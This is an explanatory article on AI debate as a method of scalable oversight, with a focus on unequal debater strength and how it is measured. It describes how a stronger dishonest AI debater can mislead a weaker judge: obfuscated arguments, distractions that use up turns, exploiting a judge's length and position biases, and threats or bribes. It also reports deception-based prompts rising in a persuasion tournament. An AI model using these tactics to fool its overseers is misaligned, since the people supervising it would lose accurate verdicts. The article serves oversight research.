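# Unequal strength in AI debate: matched debaters, handicaps and random sides

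## How AI debate works and why it assumes equal debaters

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while at the AI company OpenAI. In a web summary with the same title (2018), OpenAI compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, whose members know less than either expert but may still be able to tell which has the better argument.

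AI debate is part of scalable oversight, the research on how to supervise AI systems once they are more capable than the people checking them. A common way to train a language model is to have people rate its answers and reward the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. Debate adds an opponent who is rewarded for pointing out when an answer only sounds good.

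### The rules of the game

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge in step 4 to give the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. During training, the developer runs the game many times and rewards the winners. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

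These rules don't force anyone to lie, because both debaters may pick the same answer and compete over who supports it better. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, since testing whether honesty wins requires someone to argue for a false answer. The debater with the true answer is then called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either of them believes.

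The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood will usually lose to a competent opponent, and training debaters to win will push both towards the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

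### Why one line of argument can be enough

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

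A full case for either place would cover the beaches, Alaska's summers, the time of year, whether Hawaii beats both, and the counterpoints to each of these. That tree of arguments has far too many branches to show anyone, so the judge sees a single path through it. The path is informative because each debater picked the strongest move it could find at every turn. Alice would have used a better objection than the passport if she had one, and if Bob has no answer to her objection, there probably is none.

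That "probably" depends on how good a debater Bob is. If he has never heard of expedited passports, he loses, the judge picks Alaska, and the transcript looks just like one in which the passport objection was sound. Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves are good. A game between a professional and a beginner would be poor evidence about the professional's opening, because the beginner would not have exploited a bad one.

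Another of their examples, in which the debate is over how many primes lie below some large number, shows how much Bob may need to know. Alice states a total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add, subtract and do one easy check, but Bob has to know at every split which count is false. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty splits. If Alice has counted one non-prime as prime and Bob guesses at random, his chance of reaching that number is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After a single wrong guess, all the remaining counts are true, and Alice wins with a false total.

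Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. When two optimal players debate before it, this judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The theorem excludes a skill gap because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. OpenAI concedes that training is not guaranteed to produce such play.

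### The assumption of equal strength

In a section on symmetry in their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues write that debate relies on debaters "approximately matched in strength", because if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They consider equal strength easy to arrange, since a developer can run both debaters on the same network weights. This is self-play, the technique that produced the strongest programs for Go and chess.

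Later researchers included equal ability in the definition of debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes debate as an argument between two equally capable experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), where LLMs are large language models, describes it as an argument between two equally capable AIs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still defines it that way, and both its debaters run on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

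Self-play ensures that the debaters are equally strong only while they are copies of the same model. In cross-play, the debaters are two different models, or two versions of one model with extra help for one of them, so nothing ensures that they are equal. Giving the debaters different roles can also make them unequal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge, in which one player generates an answer and the other criticises it. Debate training did better than training on the AI judge's ratings alone, but the paper calls balancing the players critical, because an unconstrained critic may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

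Theorists have tried to loosen the condition. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the original protocol assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version in which the honest side can argue efficiently even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises their later protocol, which lets the honest side win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's, provided that certain stability assumptions hold. These results are theorems about formal games, and they don't establish whether language models arguing in prose meet their conditions.

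### Three inequalities that are easy to confuse

If debater A wins 70 of 100 debates against debater B, the result could have several explanations, each calling for a different fix. A may be better at arguing, may have been assigned the true answer more often, or may have always spoken last. The judge may also have been unable to follow either debater and decided on style.

The skill gap is the difference in strength between the two debaters. Pairing debaters of similar strength is meant to keep the gap small, and a handicap (a limit or score penalty on the stronger debater) is meant to offset it.

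The judge gap is the difference in knowledge or reasoning ability between the debaters and the judge. Debate is only useful if there is some gap, because a judge who could answer the question alone would have little need for debaters. But if the gap is too large, debate can fail even when the debaters are equal. Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judges of varying strength. On text questions, their weakest judge, the small model Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate than when answering alone. The gap can also be too small. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a debater model with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. In three, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts compared with hearing only the answer's defender. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the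 judge at telling right answers from wrong, and its criticism made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. Debate itself is meant to bridge the judge gap, and matching debaters, handicapping them or assigning sides at random will not close it.

Some positions are also easier to argue than others. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive a debater is when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found such an advantage on a reading test, and it grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues covered more kinds of question and found that every debater did better with the true answer, but the advantage did not grow as clearly. Belief may matter separately from truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive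 when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title, and a model that sincerely believes a false answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the true one.

Speaking order is also part of a debater's position. In the first debate experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the image. Irving and colleagues report that with six pixels revealed in total, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the dishonest side had to name its false digit in advance, those figures rose to 90.4% and 87.4%. The evidence from language models is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates with alternating turns and debates with simultaneous ones, while Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because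 earlier work had found that judges leaned towards the second speaker. Random side assignment is meant to keep either debater from getting the easier answer every time, while speaking order has separate remedies, such as simultaneous turns.

### Consultancy

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the true answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who cannot check its answers. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer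 is in much the same position as the judge.

Consultancy is an extreme case of unequal debate, roughly a debate in which the weaker debater contributes nothing. When Michael and colleagues ran experiments with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference vanished when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The comparison somewhat favors debate because the adviser in a consultancy has to defend a false answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues admit that this makes consultancy a weak baseline.

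Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. They strengthened their models partly by best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts N arguments and a scoring model selects the one it scores as most persuasive. They tested stronger debaters in self-play, so both sides improved equally. The judge's accuracy in self-play is the share of debates that the honest side wins. Because both sides are equally skilled, it shows how well that judge can perceive the advantage of arguing for the truth. It doesn't show what would happen if only one debater improved.

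### The hidden-passage setup

An experiment on debate needs a judge who knows less than the debaters and an experimenter who knows the right answer. Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better, and they first tried this with the hidden image. Michael and colleagues built a text version that many later studies draw on. It uses QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long passages. They took science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters and kept hard questions, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and every reader got right with unlimited time.

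The debaters read the whole story. The judge sees the question, the true answer and the most tempting false one, but not the story. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Each debater writes up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knows are verbatim. Each round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge decides when to stop and receives a small score penalty for every extra round.

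Khan and colleagues adapted this for language models. Both debaters write simultaneously for three rounds, with 150 words per argument, and software marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and answers. AI judges reached 76% with the debate and 48% without it. Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters in the same kind of setting, making each model argue for the right answer exactly half the time (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

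Hiding the story leaves the judge uninformed but no worse at reasoning, which limits what the results can show. Debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, and Elasky and colleagues think this suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The verified quotations matter even more when debaters are unequal. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater with the false answer could invent a rival version of the story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. A skill gap on QuALITY is therefore largely a gap in choosing and framing genuine quotations. It may well understate the advantage a stronger debater would have on a question where nobody verifies the evidence.

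## How a stronger debater wins with a false answer

An unfair win is a verdict that would have gone the other way if the weaker debater had been as strong as its opponent. The definition strengthens the weaker debater because weakening the stronger one could leave two debaters who both miss the key argument. A developer can check for an unfair win by rerunning the debate with copies of the stronger model on both sides, several times because a model argues somewhat differently each time. If the false answer won the original debate but loses most of the reruns, the skill gap probably decided the original verdict.

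Many wrong verdicts would still occur if the honest side were as strong as its opponent. These are not unfair wins, because the problem is the question, the rules or the judge, and better matching won't fix it.

### A refutation that the honest side misses

Suppose the question is whether a lorry can pass under a bridge, and the true answer is no. Alice, the stronger debater, argues for yes. She opens with the facts that the sign on the bridge gives a clearance of 4.2 metres and the lorry's papers give its height as 4.0 metres. Bob, the honest debater, has three possible replies. After Bob replies, Alice gets one more statement before the judge decides.

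| Bob's reply | Alice's best answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The council resurfaced the road this spring, so the sign is out of date. | The new surface is 5 centimetres thick, which leaves 15 centimetres to spare. | Alice |
| Signs like this one are often wrong. | Inspectors confirmed the figure last year. | Alice |
| The papers leave out the refrigeration unit on the roof, which adds 40 centimetres. | She has none. | Bob |

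We find perfect play by working backwards from the last column. A perfect Bob chooses the reply that Alice can't answer, so he wins and the judge picks the true answer. But if Bob doesn't know about the refrigeration unit, he has to choose between two replies that both lose. The judge then picks the false answer after reading an exchange in which every statement may be true. Fact-checking the transcript would not have caught the mistake, because the transcript doesn't mention the refrigeration unit.

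Alice can make such a miss more likely by choosing her opening to suit her opponent. If Bob has an even chance of spotting any given refutation, he finds at least one 7 times in 8 when her opening has three, but only half the time when it has one. The choice only matters because Bob is imperfect, since a perfect opponent would beat both openings. Long debates also help her. If Bob has to find the only good reply at five successive points, with a 90% chance at each, he gets through all five 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). With ten such points, he gets through them all 35% of the time.

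Something like this happened in the reading-test debates that Khan and colleagues put before human judges. The judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For each error, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled one or more causes. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater chose its quotations poorly. Often the story contained a passage that proved the true answer or disproved something the opponent had claimed, and the honest debater didn't quote it. It also wasted turns by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, it failed to respond adequately to its opponent. The judges were at fault less often. They misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the wrong verdicts, and made an invalid leap of logic in 2%.

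Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, so none of these errors came from a mismatch in strength. Equal strength isn't enough if the honest side is too weak to find the evidence it needs. When Khan and colleagues used weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, as debaters, human judges were right less often. A weak honest side facing a strong opponent would presumably miss at least as much evidence, but the error analysis doesn't cover unequal pairs. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would overlook the decisive passage.

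### Strength as a larger search

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a mathematical game. They mostly assume perfect play, but they briefly discuss debaters who play imperfectly. They expect stronger debaters to win even from positions that favor their weaker opponents, as happens when people play Go. In the lorry debate, Bob is the weaker debater, and he loses even though he has the true answer and a winning reply.

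They also expect a losing debater to complicate the game on purpose, because a more complicated game has a less predictable result. If Bob did mention the refrigeration unit, Alice might bring up tyre pressure, the load on each axle and the slope of the road, in the hope that Bob or the judge would lose track of the argument.

Kovařík and Carey suggest studying unequal debaters by running the same debating algorithm on both sides with different amounts of computation. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that rates each possible move by playing out many continuations from it. The debater that can run more playouts is the stronger one. Suppose Bob has twenty possible replies, only one of which refutes Alice, and he has time to examine five of them at random. He finds the right one a quarter of the time. With four times the computation, he could examine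 all twenty and would always find it.

This lets an experimenter set the skill gap precisely. Best-of-N sampling offers similar control for language models, since one model can draft sixteen arguments while its copy drafts one. Kovařík and Carey propose the idea but report no experiment with it. This control also captures only the strength that comes from searching longer. If Alice knows about the refrigeration unit and Bob can't learn about it, extra computation won't help him. A debater that knows what impresses a particular judge has another kind of advantage.

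### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob lost because he lacked a fact that a stronger debater would have found. In other debates, nobody can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in tests with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which almost every step was correct. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

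Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest side shows that a standard test classifies the number as composite, and it proves step by step that the test is reliable. The dishonest side picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

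At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest side can't tell which. If it could reliably tell, it could keep narrowing the range until only a factor was left, and factoring a number this large is far beyond any known practical method. In the prime-counting debate, a strong enough Bob could see which half was wrong, but here he can only insist that one of the two claims must be false. The dishonest side can likewise insist that some step in the honest proof is wrong, though it can't say which one.

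The judge could try checking steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check twenty. The chance of finding the false step is 2%. The other 98% of the time, all twenty steps are sound, and the judge can't tell the argument from one with no false steps.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. The honest side could probably convince the judge that an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The opponent's failure to point to an error would then count in the proof's favor. They found no similar way to tell honest arguments from false ones in their physics debates, which included problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every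 physics question they were studying, and the only way to find the error was to go through every step. The judge couldn't rely on length either, because one honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, and Barnes and Christiano think that is probably unreasonable to expect.

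The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where its own error is. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe:

1. Take the answer to be defended.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support the answer even if it were false.
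4. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
5. Repeat.

After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false claims that make its answer easy to defend.

Matching the debaters' strength doesn't prevent this, because building the argument takes much less work than finding the flaw in it. A copy of the dishonest debater arguing the honest side wouldn't find the flaw either, and the false answer would win again. The verdict is therefore wrong, but the win isn't unfair, because unequal strength didn't cause it. A skill gap extends the problem to more questions, since a weaker debater may miss a flaw that an equal opponent would find. Those extra verdicts would change in a rerun with matched debaters.

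The honest debater may have good reason to distrust the argument but be unable to explain it to the judge. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that an approach is suspicious, but a layperson can't check that intuition. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument a layperson can verify at every step.

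They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify within its limits. In the complexity-theory analogy, debate between debaters that run in polynomial time covers only a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA contains the problems for which someone can write a complete proof of manageable length that a judge can check with the help of random choices. The practical evidence for the problem is a set of worked examples by people deliberately looking for weaknesses, and it doesn't show how often a model trained to win debates would find the same trick.

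An honest debater can also run out of turns, even when it knows exactly what is wrong with the opponent's answer. In the simplified game that Kovařík and Carey analyze, the world is a list of features, each argument reveals one of them and each debater gets N arguments. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, perfect play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. With one more relevant feature, the verdict can be completely wrong. For example, if a statement is true only when eleven conditions hold and each debater has ten arguments, an honest debater who needs to establish all eleven will fall one short if the opponent reveals only irrelevant features.

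The dishonest side can also use up those turns by raising a misleading problem that the honest side has to explain away. In the harshest version, one such distraction takes the honest side several turns to answer. Kovařík and Carey constructed these worst cases, which arise under perfect play and so don't depend on a skill gap. A stronger debater would probably think of more distractions, but a weaker one can stall with only a few good ones.

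### Playing to the judge's habits

A debater can also win for reasons unrelated to whether its argument is sound. Kovařík and Carey compare this to exploiting a software bug, except that the bug is in the human judge. Their examples include bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes it can. Barnes and Christiano saw subtler tactics in their free-form debates, where dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and settled on a meaning later, drew attention away from the weak parts of their case, or deliberately misread their opponents.

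Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored longer arguments, even when they were worse. They had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo compete on 291 questions with arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and the longer arguments did better. AI judges also favored answers in certain positions, for example choosing answer A over answer B even after the researchers had swapped the two. And they sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.

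When both debaters exploit a judge's habit equally well, the effect mostly cancels out. If length wins, two copies of one model will both write at length, so neither gains much. The habit causes unfair wins when only the stronger debater has learned to exploit it. A model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because training it to win debates rewards whatever the judge responds to. Even researchers can mistake it for better arguing. When Khan and colleagues had their models revise arguments in response to criticism, the win rate rose, but the arguments also got longer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge just liked them long, so they imposed strict word limits. They also had AI judges decide every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. Both measures work only against habits the designer already knows about.

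A debater has more room for such tactics when writing freely than when quoting. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which debaters could only quote the story, only argue, or do both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only.

Khan and colleagues measured judges' confidence in their own verdicts, not whether judges prefer confident-sounding debaters, a preference that would be open to the same abuse. AI judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% sure of its choice even when swapping the answers had changed its verdict. Discarding its uncertain verdicts would therefore still leave some that depended only on the answers' positions. Human judges' confidence was a better guide and, if anything, too low. Discarding their verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

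Kovařík and Carey conclude from their model that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A designer can easily test for this difference without knowing any of the right answers. Finding no large difference is weak reassurance, though, because a judge who always prefers the longer argument will do so in either order.

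### A test from the courts

A Philadelphia court policy created something close to an experiment on how much an advocate matters. From April 1993, the courts sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and the other four to private lawyers appointed by a judge. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. They estimate that public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. These estimates correct for the many defendants who changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Without the correction, 54.3% of those first assigned to the public defender were convicted of murder, against 56.5% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The difference in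 life sentences, 19.5% against 26.2%, was too large to put down to chance. Representation can therefore change the outcome of a murder case, but the study doesn't isolate skill at arguing. Public defenders were salaried and worked in teams with investigators, while appointed lawyers received a low flat fee for preparation. Judges and lawyers interviewed for the study gave institutional reasons why appointed lawyers tended to prepare less well. Defendants first assigned to the public defender also pleaded guilty more often (38% against 28%), so part of the effect may have come from plea bargaining rather than from persuading a judge or jury. The researchers also didn't know who was actually guilty, so the study can't show whether better representation made the verdicts more accurate.

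### When the stronger debater is honest

A stronger debater also wins when it argues for the true answer. The verdict is then correct, and it would usually have been the same against an equally strong opponent. But sometimes an equally strong dishonest opponent would have convinced the judge of its false answer. By the definition above, the stronger debater's win is then also unfair, and the verdict was correct only because that debater happened to have the true answer.

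Even correct verdicts may depend more on the debaters' skill than on which answer is true. Suppose the stronger debater wins 90% of its debates whichever answer it has, and argues for the true answer half the time. The judge is then right in 90% of the debates where the stronger debater has the true answer and 10% of those where it has the false one. Overall the judge is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

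Now suppose the truth helps a little, so that the stronger debater wins 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one. The judge is then right in 57.5% of debates (the average of 95% and 20%). If an experimenter always gave the stronger debater the true answer, the same judge would be right in 95% of debates between the same two debaters.

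## Measuring how unequal two debaters are

Researchers measure the skill gap between debaters by running cross-play debates under every arrangement of answers and order, then turning the results into ratings. Using every arrangement separates skill from the advantages of an easier answer or a better place in the transcript. Khan and colleagues set out the procedure, and several later tournaments use versions of it.

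### From debates to a win rate

1. Choose a set of questions with two candidate answers each.
2. Have debater A argue for one answer and debater B for the other on every question.
3. Run all the debates again with the answers swapped.
4. Show the judge every transcript twice, the second time with the debaters in the opposite order.
5. Average A's win rate over the four combinations.
6. Do the same for other pairs, then fit one Elo rating per debater to all the averages.

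The following invented win rates for A against B show why the swaps matter.

| A's answer | A appears first | A appears second |
|---|---|---|
| True | 86% | 78% |
| False | 46% | 38% |

A wins 62% on average, so it is somewhat stronger than B. Running only the top-left combination would give A a win rate of 86%, and running only the bottom-right combination would make B look stronger. Assigning answers at random would also remove the bias on average, but swapping them removes it on every question.

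A judge's verdict can depend more on the answer being defended than on who defends it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes a tournament in which four models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, before Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every pair argued both positions. In the simultaneous debates, agreement among the judge's 24 verdicts on a question averaged 84.5%, even though the debaters swapped positions. When a judge picks the same answer whoever defends it, each debater wins one of the pair's two debates, for a win rate of 50%. A small measured gap can therefore mean either that the debaters are well matched or that the judge would have picked the same answer regardless of who defended it.

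Swapping the order is easy when debaters write simultaneously, because software can rearrange the statements within a round. Khan and colleagues kept names and answer letters out of the debaters' prompts so that a rearranged transcript would still make sense. If debaters take turns, the second speaker's statement replies to the first, so the researcher has to rerun the debate with the other debater going first. In the opinion tournament, turn-taking strongly favored the second speaker in every pairing except one.

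None of these steps requires knowing the right answers, so a developer can measure a skill gap on the questions that debate is meant for, which nobody can yet answer. Measuring the truth advantage, however, requires an answer key.

### Turning win rates into ratings

A win rate compares only two debaters. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put any number of them on one scale. If debater 1 has the rating E1 and debater 2 has the rating E2, the formula predicts:

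win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E2 − E1)/400</sup>)

When two debaters have equal Elo ratings, each has a predicted win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger debater's predicted win rate to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect these predictions, so the researcher fixes one debater's rating at zero. Khan and colleagues did this for Claude 2.1 writing a single draft. They chose the ratings that minimised the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates, and resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. TrueSkill, a different rating system, ranked the debaters in the same order.

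The formula also works backwards:

lead = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A's 62% win rate converts to a lead of 85 rating points. Such estimates are more reliable with more debates. If we treat debates as independent, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points, or 28 rating points, with 582 debates (291 questions, each argued both ways). With only 50 debates, it is about 100 rating points, which is too wide to distinguish a modest lead from no lead.

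### Separate ratings for true and false answers

Using an answer key, Khan and colleagues fit two more ratings for each debater, one for arguing the true answer and one for arguing the false one. They apply the same formula to the honest debater's true-side rating and the dishonest debater's false-side rating. A debater's truth advantage is the difference between its true-side and false-side ratings.

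In the invented example, A wins 82% of debates with the true answer and 42% with the false one. In points, A is 263 ahead of B when A is honest and 56 behind when A is dishonest. A's lead is the average of +263 and −56, or 104 points. The two debaters' average truth advantage is half the difference between +263 and −56, or 160 points. Finding out whose truth advantage is larger takes at least three debaters who have all debated one another.

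The lead of 104 points is larger than the 85 points calculated from the overall win rate. The Elo curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so averaging the win rates first makes the debaters look closer than they are. With a truth advantage of 200 points, a lead of 200 comes out as 151. To compare the lead with the truth advantage, a developer should calculate both from the separate win rates.

### Khan and colleagues' tournament

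Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Some versions used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 drafts. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. Some used both. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

Khan and colleagues used Swiss pairing, another method from chess, in which each round matches debaters with similar records who haven't met before. They stopped after four rounds because the ratings looked representative and a fifth didn't seem worth the cost. That made 40 pairings, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to meet every other. Each pair debated 291 QuALITY questions twice, swapping answers the second time, for a total of roughly 23,000 debates.

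GPT-4-Turbo with 8, 16 or 32 drafts took the top three places. The choice of underlying model mattered most, and best-of-N sampling helped more than critique-and-refinement. Extra drafts eventually stopped helping, since the 16-draft version won 50.5% of its debates against the 32-draft version.

Averaged over three AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts had 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had −60. From these ratings, the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 59% of its debates against Claude and 76% against GPT-3.5. But no two of these three debaters met in the tournament. Swiss pairing mostly produces close matches, so the tournament estimates large gaps through chains of shared opponents. A study concerned with badly mismatched debaters would do better to run those matches directly.

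The truth advantage grew with a debater's overall rating, including when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. This is encouraging for debates between equals, but a strong debater can still do harm when it has the false answer. Suppose an improvement adds 150 points to a debater's true-side rating and 50 to its false-side rating. Its truth advantage grows by 100 points, so the judge will be right more often when it debates a copy of itself. But it will also win more often with the false answer against an opponent that hasn't improved.

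### The lead that cancels the truth advantage

We can use the ratings to estimate how large a lead the dishonest side can have while the honest side still usually wins. This estimate comes from a simplified model, not an experiment. The model assumes that both debaters have a truth advantage of 200 points and that we can subtract the dishonest side's lead from it. If the dishonest side leads by 100 points, the honest side is still 100 points ahead overall and wins 64% of the time.

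| Lead of the dishonest side | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 300 | 36% |
| 400 | 24% |

The break-even point is a lead equal to the truth advantage. Beyond it, the judge would do better to pick the loser. If the debaters have different truth advantages, the break-even lead is the average of the two.

A truth advantage of 200 points is realistic for Khan and colleagues' setting, because their AI judge's 76% accuracy in self-play corresponds to about that figure. The 88% accuracy of human judges corresponds to nearly 350 points, so a dishonest debater would need a much larger lead in persuasiveness, as measured with human judges, to fool them.

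GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts is rated 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts. If that gap is accurate, GPT-4-Turbo would win about half of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo when arguing for the false answer. The true share is probably higher, because the overall ratings understate GPT-4-Turbo's lead and because the weaker model gains less from arguing for the true answer, so GPT-4-Turbo needs a smaller lead to break even.

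A developer can also tell which side of the break-even point a pair is on without calculating ratings, by checking whether the stronger debater wins more than half of its debates when it has the false answer. The debater that won 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one is far beyond that point. Its lead is 376 points, while the truth advantage is 135.

### What later tournaments changed

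Later researchers have used ratings to compare prompts as well as models. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both debaters with different prompts. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they kept the half with the higher Elo ratings and had a model write variations on those. For comparison, they developed one deliberately inept style by keeping the worst prompts instead. In one run with a small model, the average rating of the rationality prompts rose above 750, while the inept prompts stayed below 300. For a gap that size, the Elo formula predicts that the rationality prompts would win at least 93% of the time. Using the same model for both debaters therefore doesn't make them equal if their instructions differ.

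Prompts with higher ratings also led the judge to more correct answers on new questions (a correlation of 0.892 in a run with ten questions). The comparison included the inept prompts, which probably account for some of the correlation. In the last two generations of the run described above, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality, so a high rating doesn't show that a debater wins by fair means.

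The questions in the opinion tournament had no true answers, so the researchers split the ratings by belief. They asked each model repeatedly for its own view, then rated it separately for arguing with that view and against it. With only four models, every pair could debate, so the ratings didn't rely on comparing models through long chains of shared opponents. In simultaneous debates, OpenAI's o3 came first with 110.7 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 12.9, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below zero. Unlike the truth advantage on QuALITY, a model's advantage when arguing for its own view did not grow with its strength. In the turn-taking debates, this advantage was small for o3, the strongest model, and also for Gemini, one of the weakest.

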